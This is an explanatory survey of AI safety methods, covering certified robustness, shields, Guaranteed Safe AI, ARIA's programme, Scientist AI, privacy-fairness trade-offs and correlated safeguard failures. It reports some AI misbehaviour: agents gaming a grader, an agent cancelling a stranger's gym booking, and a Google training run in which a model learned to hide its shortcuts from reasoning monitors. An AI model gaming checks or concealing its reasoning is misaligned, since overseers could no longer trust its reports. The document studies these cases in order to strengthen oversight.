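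Suppose a neuron computes $\text{ReLU}(2a - b)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The exact inputs are unknown, but $a$ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and $b$ between 0.1 and 0.3. The smallest possible value of $2a - b$ is $2(0.4) - 0.3 = 0.5$ and the largest is $2(0.6) - 0.1 = 1.1$. Both are positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged, and the output must lie in $[0.5, 1.1]$.

Interval bound propagation does this for every neuron in a layer and passes the resulting ranges on to the next layer. If $W^+$ holds a layer's positive weights, $W^-$ its negative ones and $c$ its constant terms, inputs between $l$ and $u$ give outputs between

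$$\text{ReLU}(W^+ l + W^- u + c) \quad \text{and} \quad \text{ReLU}(W^+ u + W^- l + c)$$

The ranges are always valid but often wider than necessary. For example, if a later neuron subtracted the output above from an exact copy of that output, the result would always be 0, but the method would return a range from −0.6 to 0.6 because it treats the two copies as if they could vary separately. The excess width builds up from layer to layer, and in an ordinary network the final ranges are usually too wide to prove anything.

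Certified training produces networks with narrower ranges. For each training picture, the program computes the range of every class's score over all slightly altered versions of the picture, then calculates the loss from the lowest possible score for the correct class and the highest for the others. If a road-sign classifier scores "stop" between 2.0 and 3.0 and "yield" between 0.5 and 1.5 on a picture of a stop sign, the worst case is 2.0 against 1.5. No such alteration can change the answer, but the loss is still 0.47, so training keeps pushing the two ranges apart.

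A common test uses CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object. In 2018 Sven Gowal and colleagues at DeepMind allowed each colour value to change by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Their network classified 49% of unaltered photographs correctly, and they proved that 32% of all the photographs would be classified correctly under every such change. By 2024 the best methods had raised this proven share to only about 35%. The share was about 63% when each value could change by up to 2 instead of 8. Ordinary networks classify over 95% of unaltered photographs correctly.

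The networks in these experiments typically have seven layers and about 17 million parameters, less than a fiftieth as many as VaultGemma. Slower verifiers, which run after training, can sometimes handle larger networks. In 2022, an annual contest for these verifiers included an image classifier with 138 million parameters.

The properties are also narrow. Besides certifying stability under small changes to pixels, researchers have proved that small text classifiers keep their answer when words are swapped for near-synonyms. They have also proved that a 300-neuron network in an experimental aircraft collision-avoidance system never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. *Science of Safe AI* points out that limits on pixel changes poorly describe the rain, fog and altered signs that vision systems face in practice. No comparable certificate appears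 to exist for the free-text answers of a frontier chatbot.

### Average limits and hard limits

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a cost for harm. If $r_t$ and $c_t$ are the reward and cost at step $t$, training looks for the behaviour that satisfies

$$\max \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big] \le d$$

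The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over many runs. Training usually enforces the limit with a multiplier, as fairness training does.

In a 2023 experiment called Safe RLHF, Dai and colleagues at Peking University trained a language model with 7 billion parameters using two other models, one that scored answers for helpfulness and one that scored them for harm. Training maximised the helpfulness score while limiting the average harm score. After three rounds, the share of harmful answers on their test prompts had fallen from 53.1% to 2.5%. At that rate, a million such prompts would still produce about 25,000 harmful answers. A limit on the average harm score permits this because harmless answers can offset harmful ones.

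A shield enforces a limit at every step. Its designers first work out a safe set, which contains only situations from which the system can always stay within the limit. Before each action, the shield predicts the result. If the action would take the system outside the safe set, the shield substitutes one that keeps it inside.

Suppose a robot can slow down by 2 metres per second every second. At speed $v$ it needs $v^2/4$ metres to stop, so with $d$ metres between it and a wall, its safety margin is

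$$h = d - \frac{v^2}{4}$$

The safe set contains every situation in which $h$ is at least zero. At 4 metres per second and 5 metres from the wall, the margin is 1. If the robot kept that speed for another half second, it would be 3 metres from the wall and need 4 to stop, so a collision would be inevitable. The shield brakes instead, and half a second later the robot is 3.25 metres away at 3 metres per second, with a margin of 1 still. Engineers call a function such as $h$ a control barrier function if some available action can always keep it from falling below zero.

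The proof assumes that the brakes deliver their full force. On a wet floor that halves this force, the robot would need 8 metres to stop and would hit the wall at about 2.4 metres per second, even though the shield worked as designed.

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, argue that this is a bigger problem for agents built on language models. A shield needs to know how actions affect safety, and nobody has an equation that predicts the effects of sending an email. Most tools for such agents therefore check proposed steps against written rules, as CaMeL's policies check where data may go. Among the tools Bensalem and colleagues cite, AgentSpec prevented unsafe executions in over 90% of cases with coding agents. Agent-C achieved perfect compliance with rules about the order of events in retail and airline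 tasks, though compliance protects only against harms the rules cover.

They also argue that no single check can be enough, because the necessary facts become known at different times. A care robot's plan to visit three rooms can be checked against the house rules in advance, but the robot can learn only on the day that a room is closed for a medical procedure, and can detect only while moving that it is about to slip. They propose a separate check for each stage. If each check holds with a probability of at least 99%, all three hold together with a probability of at least 97%, even if their failures are related. Estimating those probabilities for a language-model agent, whose successive actions depend on one another, is still an open problem.

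### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposed giving whole AI systems a numerical guarantee. Its strongest form is a proof that the system always meets its specification, and a weaker one is an upper limit on the probability of harm. The model, which they call a world model, must cover every future effect of the system that matters to the specification. They grade each of the three parts on a scale:

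| Part | Low on the scale | High on the scale |
|---|---|---|
| World model | Trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect | Model verified against the laws of physics |
| Specification | Judges' general impressions of safety | Complete formal account of what people want |
| Verifier | Improvised tests | Proof short enough for a person to read |

The difficulty depends on the task. One of their examples is an AI that translates programs from the language C into Rust. The specification is that the new program behaves like the old one and lacks certain security flaws, and the world model covers the program's possible inputs and what an attacker can do. Another example is a household robot that must not harm anyone. The specification and the world model are both far harder to write for the robot.

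The main objection is that a proof covers only the specification and the world model, and the world may be too complicated to model well enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply first that the guarantee can allow for errors in the model. If the model has at most a probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong at each step, a plan proved safe for $n$ steps is safe in reality with probability at least

$$(1 - \varepsilon)^n$$

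With an error rate of 1 in 10,000, this gives 99% for 100 steps but only 37% for 10,000. The calculation makes the uncertainty explicit, but somebody still has to justify the error rate, and a long-running agent needs a very low one.

One suggestion for handling human behaviour is that the model should list everything a person might do, and the verifier should check every possibility. This avoids having to predict people, but it risks forbidding nearly everything. For example, if the model assumes that any pedestrian might step into the road at any moment, a car can be certain of passing verification only if it stays parked.

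Dalrymple and colleagues' boldest reply is that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity would show that accurate world models are possible. That may be true, but a guarantee needs a model open to human inspection, and they accept that interpretability and accuracy may conflict. Their more convincing reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that using a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit. If the model states that a floor is dry, for example, an engineer can check the floor.

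### How ARIA changed its aims

Dalrymple also directed Safeguarded AI, a research programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Its first thesis, published in early 2024, aimed to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should run only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies its safety.

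The programme had set aside £18 million to fine-tune specialised AI for this work, but Dalrymple cancelled that part. In a November 2025 interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, he explained that frontier models had improved faster than he expected, that they would soon have many of the abilities he needed anyway, and that he would probably have turned down every team that applied.

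In the second version of the thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), the £18 million moves to open-source tools that AI agents and people can use to write, store and check formal models and proofs. Its author, Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme therefore aims to make society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity.

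Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control. HACMS, a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA, is a good precedent. Verified software used in the programme, such as the seL4 microkernel (the small core of an operating system), withstood sustained attack by testers, even when it ran aboard a helicopter.

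A verified firewall can protect a power station from an attack by an AI without anyone having proved anything about that AI. This is practical when models improve faster than the methods for verifying them, but it does not make the model itself safer. The programme, which ends in late 2027, still aims to certify control systems that contain neural networks, by combining the main controller with a monitor and a backup. Ammann acknowledges that proving directly that a neural network keeps a power grid stable may not be feasible. She is more hopeful about neural certificates, which are functions, like the robot's safety margin, that an AI learns through training. Checking such a function with a verifier is much easier than finding it.

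### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to build an AI that predicts without pursuing goals. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) presents the design, called Scientist AI, and a theorem about its safety.

The Predictor at its centre estimates how likely a statement is to be true given the training data. Two features are meant to keep it from acquiring goals. The first, contextualisation, records most text as somebody's claim. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety: Not Optional, Not Later*, give the example of a company that calls its product safe. The training data records only that the company said so on a certain date, so the Predictor has to work out separately whether the product is safe. It learns to explain what people say instead of imitating them.

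The second feature is consequence-invariant training, which never rewards or penalizes the Predictor for the effects of its predictions. The Predictor can learn that forecasting a bank's collapse would start a run on the bank, but training does not reward it if the run happens. Observations of what happened after a prediction may be included in a later Predictor's training data, as facts to explain.

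Separate code around the Predictor proposes actions, and the Predictor vets them. Suppose an agent wants to install a software patch. The Predictor estimates that an essential service has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing without the patch and a 1 in 100 chance with it. The guardrail compares the logarithms of the odds:

$$\ln\frac{0.01}{0.99} - \ln\frac{0.001}{0.999} \approx 2.3$$

If the developer has set the threshold at 1, which allows the odds of harm to rise by a factor of about 2.7, the guardrail blocks the patch.

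The theorem concerns the risk that training produces a dangerous Predictor, one that would let serious harm past the guardrail. Bengio and colleagues group all possible Predictors by their training loss. $R$ is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group before training, and $C$ is the most that training can multiply that share. Then

$$P(\text{dangerous Predictor}) \le C \cdot R$$

If one in a billion Predictors were dangerous and training multiplied that share by at most 1,000, the risk would be one in a million. These numbers are invented, and the paper argues that the real values should be small but does not measure them. $R$ should be small because a harmful scheme would need many false reassurances that fit together, which a Predictor is very unlikely to give by chance. $C$ should be small because training never rewards the scheme's success. The second argument is weaker because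 training might still favour dangerous Predictors through some feature that also improves accuracy. The theorem assumes that this effect is limited.

The theorem does not cover harm from a single honest mistake, such as a wrong estimate about the patch. It also excludes deliberate misuse, prompt injection and flaws in the code around the Predictor. The theorem measures safety against the best estimate the training data supports, and Bengio and colleagues leave open whether that estimate would account for every hazard.

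Little of the system exists yet. The paper states what contextualisation must achieve but gives no finished algorithm. None of the work on LawZero's research page reports a trained Scientist AI, though one project tests whether existing language models can detect disturbances to their internal signals. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing power from Nvidia to train and evaluate core components at scale. *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026) reports that LawZero had about 40 staff and that its immediate goal was to build a guardrail for other companies' models. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*.

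### Cheap proofs and the right specification

In 2024 Dalrymple and colleagues listed the labour of writing proofs as a serious obstacle, since proving even simple properties of software required rare expertise. AI has since made long proofs much easier to find. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, that he had found with Claude. It was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Linford (2026), in *Open checking certifies a Riemann proof made with Claude*, reports that volunteers certified it within a day. Nobody had to read the whole proof, because a proof checker can be a small program, which Dalrymple and colleagues put at a few hundred lines of code.

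People still had to check that the formal statement was really the Riemann hypothesis. That was manageable because the statement is short, mathematicians have agreed on what it says since 1859, and it involves no model of the world. A formal version of "The chatbot never gives harmful advice" would have none of these advantages, because whether advice is harmful depends on who follows it and what happens next, and people disagree about borderline cases.

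Developers can substitute something easier to measure, but Dalrymple and colleagues warn of Goodhart's law, by which a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Lu and Bengio give the example of a cybersecurity test that OpenAI ran in 2026, in which agents had to break into software and retrieve a secret code. Some found a way to calculate the code without breaking in, and the automatic grader checked only whether the code was correct. A proof that every submitted code was correct would have been valid but would have missed the cheating. In another case, a man asked an agent whether it could move him up the waiting list for a gym class, and it did so by cancelling the booking of the person at the front.

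Defenders of formal guarantees reply that other approaches also need some statement of what the AI should do. That is a fair comparison, but it doesn't make any particular specification right. A more useful reply is that AI can also help with specifications by criticising drafts and finding cases where two versions disagree, though people still have to decide which version they meant. ARIA is funding tools for this kind of help because, as Ammann writes, trust depends on the specifications and assumptions once machines do the proving.

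Bengio and colleagues concede that a definition of harm that a powerful optimiser couldn't exploit would arguably solve the whole alignment problem. They argue that their own definition can be imperfect because only the guardrail uses it and the Predictor is never trained to satisfy it. But the agent whose actions the guardrail checks may still search for harmful actions that the definition doesn't cover.

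Proof methods that need less computation also can't help when the property is false. If some wording makes a chatbot explain how to build a weapon, no amount of computation can prove that it never does. Certified training and shields are useful because they make a property true as well as provable.

For now, the best candidates for proof are systems with narrow specifications. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. The proof would cover every order a customer could place, but biologists would still have to decide which sequences to prohibit.

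## How built-in safeguards affect one another and external checks

A lender may want a model that protects its customers' records, treats groups fairly and allows each loan refusal to be traced to its causes. Researchers have mostly tested the methods for these aims one at a time. When a developer combines them, one safeguard can weaken another or the checks that people run on the finished system. The best-studied conflict is between privacy and fairness.

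### Why private training hurts small groups most

DP-SGD shortens long gradients to a maximum length $C$ and adds noise to their sum. Suppose a batch contains 250 applicants from a large group and 3 from a small one, and the model has just two parameters, one for a pattern in each group. Gradients from the large group have length 0.5. The model has seen few people from the small group and predicts badly for them, so their gradients have length 12. With $C = 1$ and a noise multiplier of 0.8, the update looks like this:

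| | Large group | Small group |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of gradients before clipping | 125 | 36 |
| Sum after clipping | 125 | 3 |
| Typical size of the noise | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Noise as a share of the clipped sum | 0.6% | 27% |

Clipping divides the small group's influence on the model by 12 and leaves the large group's unchanged. The noise then obscures what remains of the small group's signal. Clipping can also reduce a large group's influence if its data are complicated enough to produce long gradients.

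Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) first demonstrated this in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*. They trained a small network to classify handwritten digits after cutting the number of eights in the training data from 5,851 to 500. Without privacy protection, it classified 97% of eights and 99% of twos correctly. With DP-SGD at $\varepsilon = 6.23$, it still classified 98% of twos correctly but only 77% of eights, and training for longer did not close the gap. Clipping alone or noise alone lowered accuracy on eights only to 93%. Unclipped gradients from the eights were large enough to outweigh the noise, and without noise, even clipped gradients could gradually adjust parameters that the other digits didn't use.

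The results were similar for faces and tweets. In a training set with 29,500 lighter-skinned faces and 500 darker-skinned ones, private training reduced accuracy more for the darker-skinned faces. It also reduced accuracy more for 1,000 tweets in African-American English than for 60,000 in standard American English. Group size does not fully explain these differences, because in a collection of nature photographs, the private model did well on reptiles, one of the smaller classes.

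Later results were less uniform. Demelius, Kowald and colleagues (2025), in *Private and Fair Machine Learning*, trained small networks on six datasets at $\varepsilon = 5$. Overall accuracy fell on all six, but the accuracy gap between groups widened significantly on only four. The gap in how well the model ranked people also widened on four, but not the same four. A lender that checked only one measure could therefore miss a harm that another would reveal.

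### What the impossibility proofs assume

In 2019 Cummings and colleagues proved a much starker conflict between differential privacy with $\delta = 0$ and equal opportunity, the half of equalized odds that requires equal false negative rates. As *Decision Making with Differential Privacy under a Fairness Lens* (2021) summarises the result, no classifier can satisfy both and still be more accurate than one that gives everybody the same answer. According to *On the impossibility of non-trivial accuracy under fairness constraints* (2021), the original proof covers certain populations and exact equality, and Sushant Agarwal extended it in 2020 to any population and to approximate equality.

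The argument depends mainly on the assumption that $\delta$ is zero. If training could never produce a certain model from one dataset, that model has a probability of zero, and $e^{\varepsilon}$ times zero is zero. Training could then never produce it from a dataset that differs by one record or, by changing one record at a time, from any dataset. So if training could produce a model from the lender's data, it could also produce that model from any other data. If the procedure must always be fair, each of those models has to be fair on every possible dataset, and a model that distinguishes between people will be unfair on some of them.

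DP-SGD provides a weaker form of privacy, with a positive $\delta$, so this proof does not apply to it. Jagielski and colleagues have published two algorithms that combine this weaker form with equalized odds. For some populations, exact equal opportunity rules out useful accuracy even without a privacy requirement.

*How unfair is private learning?* (2022) does allow a positive $\delta$. It proves lower limits on the accuracy gap of any private algorithm that is accurate overall. It also shows that under very strict privacy an algorithm can be fair but less accurate, because with enough noise a model can only guess, and its guesses are equally inaccurate for everyone. The limits are asymptotic: they describe a trend as quantities grow, so a lender can't use them to predict how large the gap will be on its own data.

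### Remedies

Counting each person in the small group several times to fix this would invalidate DP-SGD's privacy guarantee for those people, as Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov point out. DP-SGD adds enough noise to hide one person's clipped gradient, but a person who counts ten times can move the model ten times as far. To restore the guarantee, the developer would have to add more noise, which would hurt the small group again.

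Choosing better training settings helps somewhat. In 2023 de Oliveira and colleagues suggested that private training need not widen the gaps if developers choose settings such as the learning rate for the private model instead of copying them from an ordinary one. When Demelius and colleagues tried this, overall accuracy improved on all six datasets and the accuracy gap narrowed on three, but the extra gap due to privacy disappeared on only one. Each trial run also reveals a little more about the data, and the reported $\varepsilon$ often doesn't include this privacy loss.

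Other researchers have changed the clipping with a method called DPSGD-Global-Adapt, which shrinks all gradients by the same factor so that long ones keep their share of the update. Dividing every gradient in the example by 12 gives sums of about 10.4 and 3, the same ratio as before clipping. However, the noise rises from 0.6% to about 8% of the large group's signal, so the improvement leaves the large group worse off. Demelius and colleagues found that this method narrowed the accuracy gap on only two of the six datasets, with or without better settings.

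*SoftAdaClip* (2025) replaces the hard cap with a smooth curve that preserves more of the differences in length among long gradients. In its tests, the gaps between groups were substantially smaller under the same privacy guarantee. *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping* (2025) addresses methods that automatically lower the cap as the majority's gradients shrink during training, which cuts the minority's gradients more. It sets a minimum for the cap, which significantly improved accuracy on the worst-served class. Both remedies look promising, but an independent test like the one by Demelius and colleagues would be more convincing, because DPSGD-Global-Adapt also did well in its creators' experiments.

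Differential privacy can also protect some groups less than others. Everyone in the training data has the same $\varepsilon$, but this is only an upper limit on privacy loss, and attackers may find some groups' records easier to detect within that limit. *On the Fairness of Privacy Protection* (2025) measured these differences and reduced them by adjusting the clipping for each group. This requires group labels, which again conflicts with data minimisation.

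### How much can a private model's answers be traced?

One document's effect on an answer is the difference that training without it would make:

$$\text{effect} = P(\text{answer} \mid \text{with it}) - P(\text{answer} \mid \text{without it})$$

Differential privacy limits how much one training document can change the probability of an output. If $\delta$ is negligible, the change can't exceed $(e^{\varepsilon} - 1)/(e^{\varepsilon} + 1)$, which is 0.05 at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 0.76 at $\varepsilon = 2$. If a chatbot trained at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ gives a wrong drug dose 60% of the time, it would still do so at least 55% of the time if any one document were removed from its training data, so no single document can be the main cause. At $\varepsilon = 2$, VaultGemma's budget for each sequence, the bound allows one sequence to have a large effect.

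That much is proved. The claim that single documents have little effect in practice even at looser budgets is an inference, but some evidence supports it. For example, the small model that Ramesh and colleagues trained at $\varepsilon = 30$ learned a made-up fact only after it had appeared hundreds of times. They also found that private models tend to repeat the same false statements. A tool that ranks training documents would still rank some document first for such a statement, even if no document had caused it.

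It should still be possible to trace an answer to a large set of documents, because the limit loosens as the set grows. For example, an auditor might learn that a wrong dose came from a group of websites, but not which page it came from.

Nobody appears to have tested how accurately attribution methods work on privately trained language models. The closest measurements concern proof of ownership. Some developers train a model on unusual examples that they can later use to show that a copy is theirs, and data owners use related methods to show that somebody trained on their data. Szyller (2022), in *Conflicting Interactions Among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models*, combined such methods with differentially private training (DP-SGD) and found several conflicts. Relaxing the settings did not allow both to work well together. This is expected, because the model has to remember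 unusual examples for the ownership test to succeed, and DP-SGD prevents this.

Traceability can also undermine privacy. If a lender explains a loan refusal by showing the applicant the past customers' records that most influenced the decision, it exposes those records, however much noise it added during training to protect them. A developer could restrict these explanations to auditors, or apply differential privacy to them as well, which would make them vaguer.

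### Systematic studies of interactions

Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023), in *SoK*, looked for a common cause of such conflicts. They surveyed published interactions between defences, such as adversarial training, ownership watermarks, differential privacy and fairness constraints, and risks to security, privacy and fairness. They then asked how each defence affects overfitting (doing better on the training data than on new data) and memorisation. They measure memorisation by the same difference as in the formula above, applied to the model's prediction for the training example itself. If a classifier gives a mislabelled photograph its wrong label 95% of the time after training on it and 10% of the time when trained without it, the score is 0.85.

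Duddu and colleagues conjecture that defences interact because they reduce memorisation, increase it or depend on it. Differential privacy reduces memorisation, so it helps against several attacks that extract training data but harms the ownership watermarks that depend on memorisation. Adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist deliberately altered inputs, makes it easier for an attacker to tell whether a record was in the training data. The researchers used their conjecture to predict two interactions that nobody had studied, and their experiments confirmed both. Confirmed predictions are better evidence than an explanation fitted to known results, but there were only two, and the work focuses on classifiers, not chatbots.

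*Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (2024) proposes a check that developers can run before they combine defences. For each pair, it considers the stage at which each defence acts and whether one disturbs something the other needs. Checking three or more defences pair by pair is quick, but it could miss a problem that arises only when all of them are present. The check also ignores the model's usefulness, so defences that each reduce accuracy by a tolerable amount could pass it and together make the model too inaccurate to use. *Amulet* (2025) provides software for testing such combinations by experiment and notes that a comprehensive evaluation of the underlying factors "is still missing".

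### When training spoils a check

A built-in safeguard can also interfere with the people or programs that monitor the model. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and monitors read it for signs of cheating, such as a plan to make a faulty program pass its tests. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* reports that reading the reasoning can be far more effective than watching only actions and answers. Developers may therefore be tempted to penalise a model during training whenever its reasoning mentions a shortcut.

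In October 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) described a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts had accidentally also been applied to the model's written reasoning. Over the course of training, words related to cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. These figures come from a passage of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

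If the signs of shortcuts in the solutions are proportional to the real number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end. Shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from 11 to 46, while those it mentioned fell from 89 to 80. A monitor that counted suspicious words would have shown an improvement even though the model was cheating more.

This was one small run, and it did not lead to a production model. But in a comparable Google run where the penalty did not take the reasoning into account, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before. The penalty is therefore probably why the model stopped mentioning them in the first run.

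A model can avoid this kind of penalty equally well by no longer cheating or by no longer writing about it. Leaving the cheating out of its reasoning may well be easier to learn, because cheating often earns a reward. However, *CoT Monitoring* found that including the monitor in training can improve behaviour when the training pressure is low. Developers usually take cleaner reasoning as evidence of success, but they would see it whether the model had stopped cheating or only stopped writing about it. Google cites the case as a reason for not penalising what its models write in their reasoning.

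The same caution applies to any signal used both to train a model and to check it. Seldonian algorithms avoid the problem by testing fairness on held-out data. A developer who trains against a detector of harmful internal signals would need a second, different detector to check whether the harm was gone. Even a signal that was never used in training may be less reliable than it seems, because some models can control what they write in their reasoning when instructed to. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher on a benchmark of this ability than all current models, and that nobody knew this when the model was released because the benchmark did not yet exist.

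### Inside the model or around it

If training can make a monitor unreliable, it may seem safer to leave the model unchanged and put safeguards outside it. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defends a version of this view. It considers robots that rely on a large pretrained model for perception, planning or movement, and distinguishes three kinds of safety: a robot must not hit anything, must not do something foolish such as putting a soft toy on a hot stove, and must behave in ways that people near it can predict and trust.

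Their main argument is that a model can bypass any limit it learns in training. Even a well-trained model will meet situations unlike its training data, and if it produces a dangerous movement command, nothing stops the motors from carrying it out. Catastrophes are also rare in real data, so the model has the fewest examples of the situations where mistakes do the most harm. A separate layer can stop the movement regardless of how the model arrived at it. Engineers can test that layer by itself and change its rules without retraining the model.

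The opposing view, that safety should be a property of the model, is strongest where the danger depends on context. As Kim and colleagues acknowledge, a barrier that limits speed and force can't distinguish settings where handing someone a knife is dangerous from those where it is helpful. A model that takes the setting into account may act well in cases no rule covers. Safety built into the parameters is also distributed with an open-weight model, unlike an external barrier. Finally, a barrier around a badly behaved model has to intervene constantly, which makes the robot useless or tempts its owner to switch the barrier off.

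Kim and colleagues accept that training improves typical behaviour, and they also criticise external layers that cover only one kind of safety. Their proposed system has a monitor that assesses risk, a gate that can reject a plan and a second gate that limits physical movements. The second gate can have a guarantee like that of the braking robot in the previous section if its model of the robot is accurate. The first gate must assess whether a plan is sensible, and the tools available for this are mostly learned models, which Kim and colleagues say can hallucinate and be manipulated. This gate may therefore approve a bad plan even if the robot cannot bypass it.

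A separate layer therefore enforces a limit most reliably when an engineer can write that limit as an equation, and the argument for using one is very strong in those cases. For dangers that depend on meaning, moving the judgement outside the model does not make it reliable, but it provides a second check. That check is more useful the less often it makes the same mistakes as the model.

### When layers fail together

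Suppose a robot's planner proposes 1,000 dangerous actions a year and a gate misses 1% of them, so 10 get through. Better training cuts the proposals to 10. If the gate still misses 1%, about one dangerous action gets through every ten years. But training probably removed the obvious mistakes first. If the gate misses all 10 that remain, as many dangerous actions get through as before.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examine this problem for alignment methods. They start with ten safeguards, each of which fails 10% of the time and any one of which is enough to prevent disaster. If the failures are independent, the probability that all ten fail is $0.1^{10}$, or one in ten billion. If the safeguards always fail together, the probability is 10%, the same as with a single safeguard.

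Even a small overlap in how safeguards fail greatly increases the risk. Suppose each of the ten safeguards fails 10% of the time overall. If a condition with a 1% chance of occurring defeats all ten, and they otherwise fail independently, the chance of disaster is about 1%. That is a hundred million times what it would be if all their failures were independent. Adding more safeguards with the same weakness would hardly reduce that risk.

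Dung and Mai compared seven methods, including training on human feedback, debate between AI systems, and Scientist AI, against seven conditions that might make them fail. They tentatively conclude that the methods share many of these conditions, but differ enough that some research directions deserve priority. One condition is a sudden jump in capability, since a method may work only up to a certain level of capability. Another is an unwillingness to accept lower performance in exchange for safety. A company that drops private training because it lowers benchmark scores may well drop other safeguards that lower performance, even if they are technically very different.

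The comparison is theoretical and does not estimate how strongly real failures are correlated. It also leaves out monitoring and other external controls, which Dung and Mai consider promising additions because they work so differently from the safeguards compared. By this reasoning, a moderately reliable safeguard whose weaknesses differ from the others' can be more useful than a more reliable one that shares them. A gate built from the same language model as the robot's planner would be a poor choice, because both may misinterpret a scene in the same way.

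Several safeguards against dangerous knowledge also share weaknesses. For example, data filtering and gradient routing are both likely to fail when an attacker puts the missing information in the prompt. Filtering and circuit breaking make a better pair because their weaknesses differ. But multiplying their failure probabilities to estimate how often both will fail treats failures as chance events, and an attacker can cause them deliberately. O'Brien and colleagues defeated this pair by combining two attacks.
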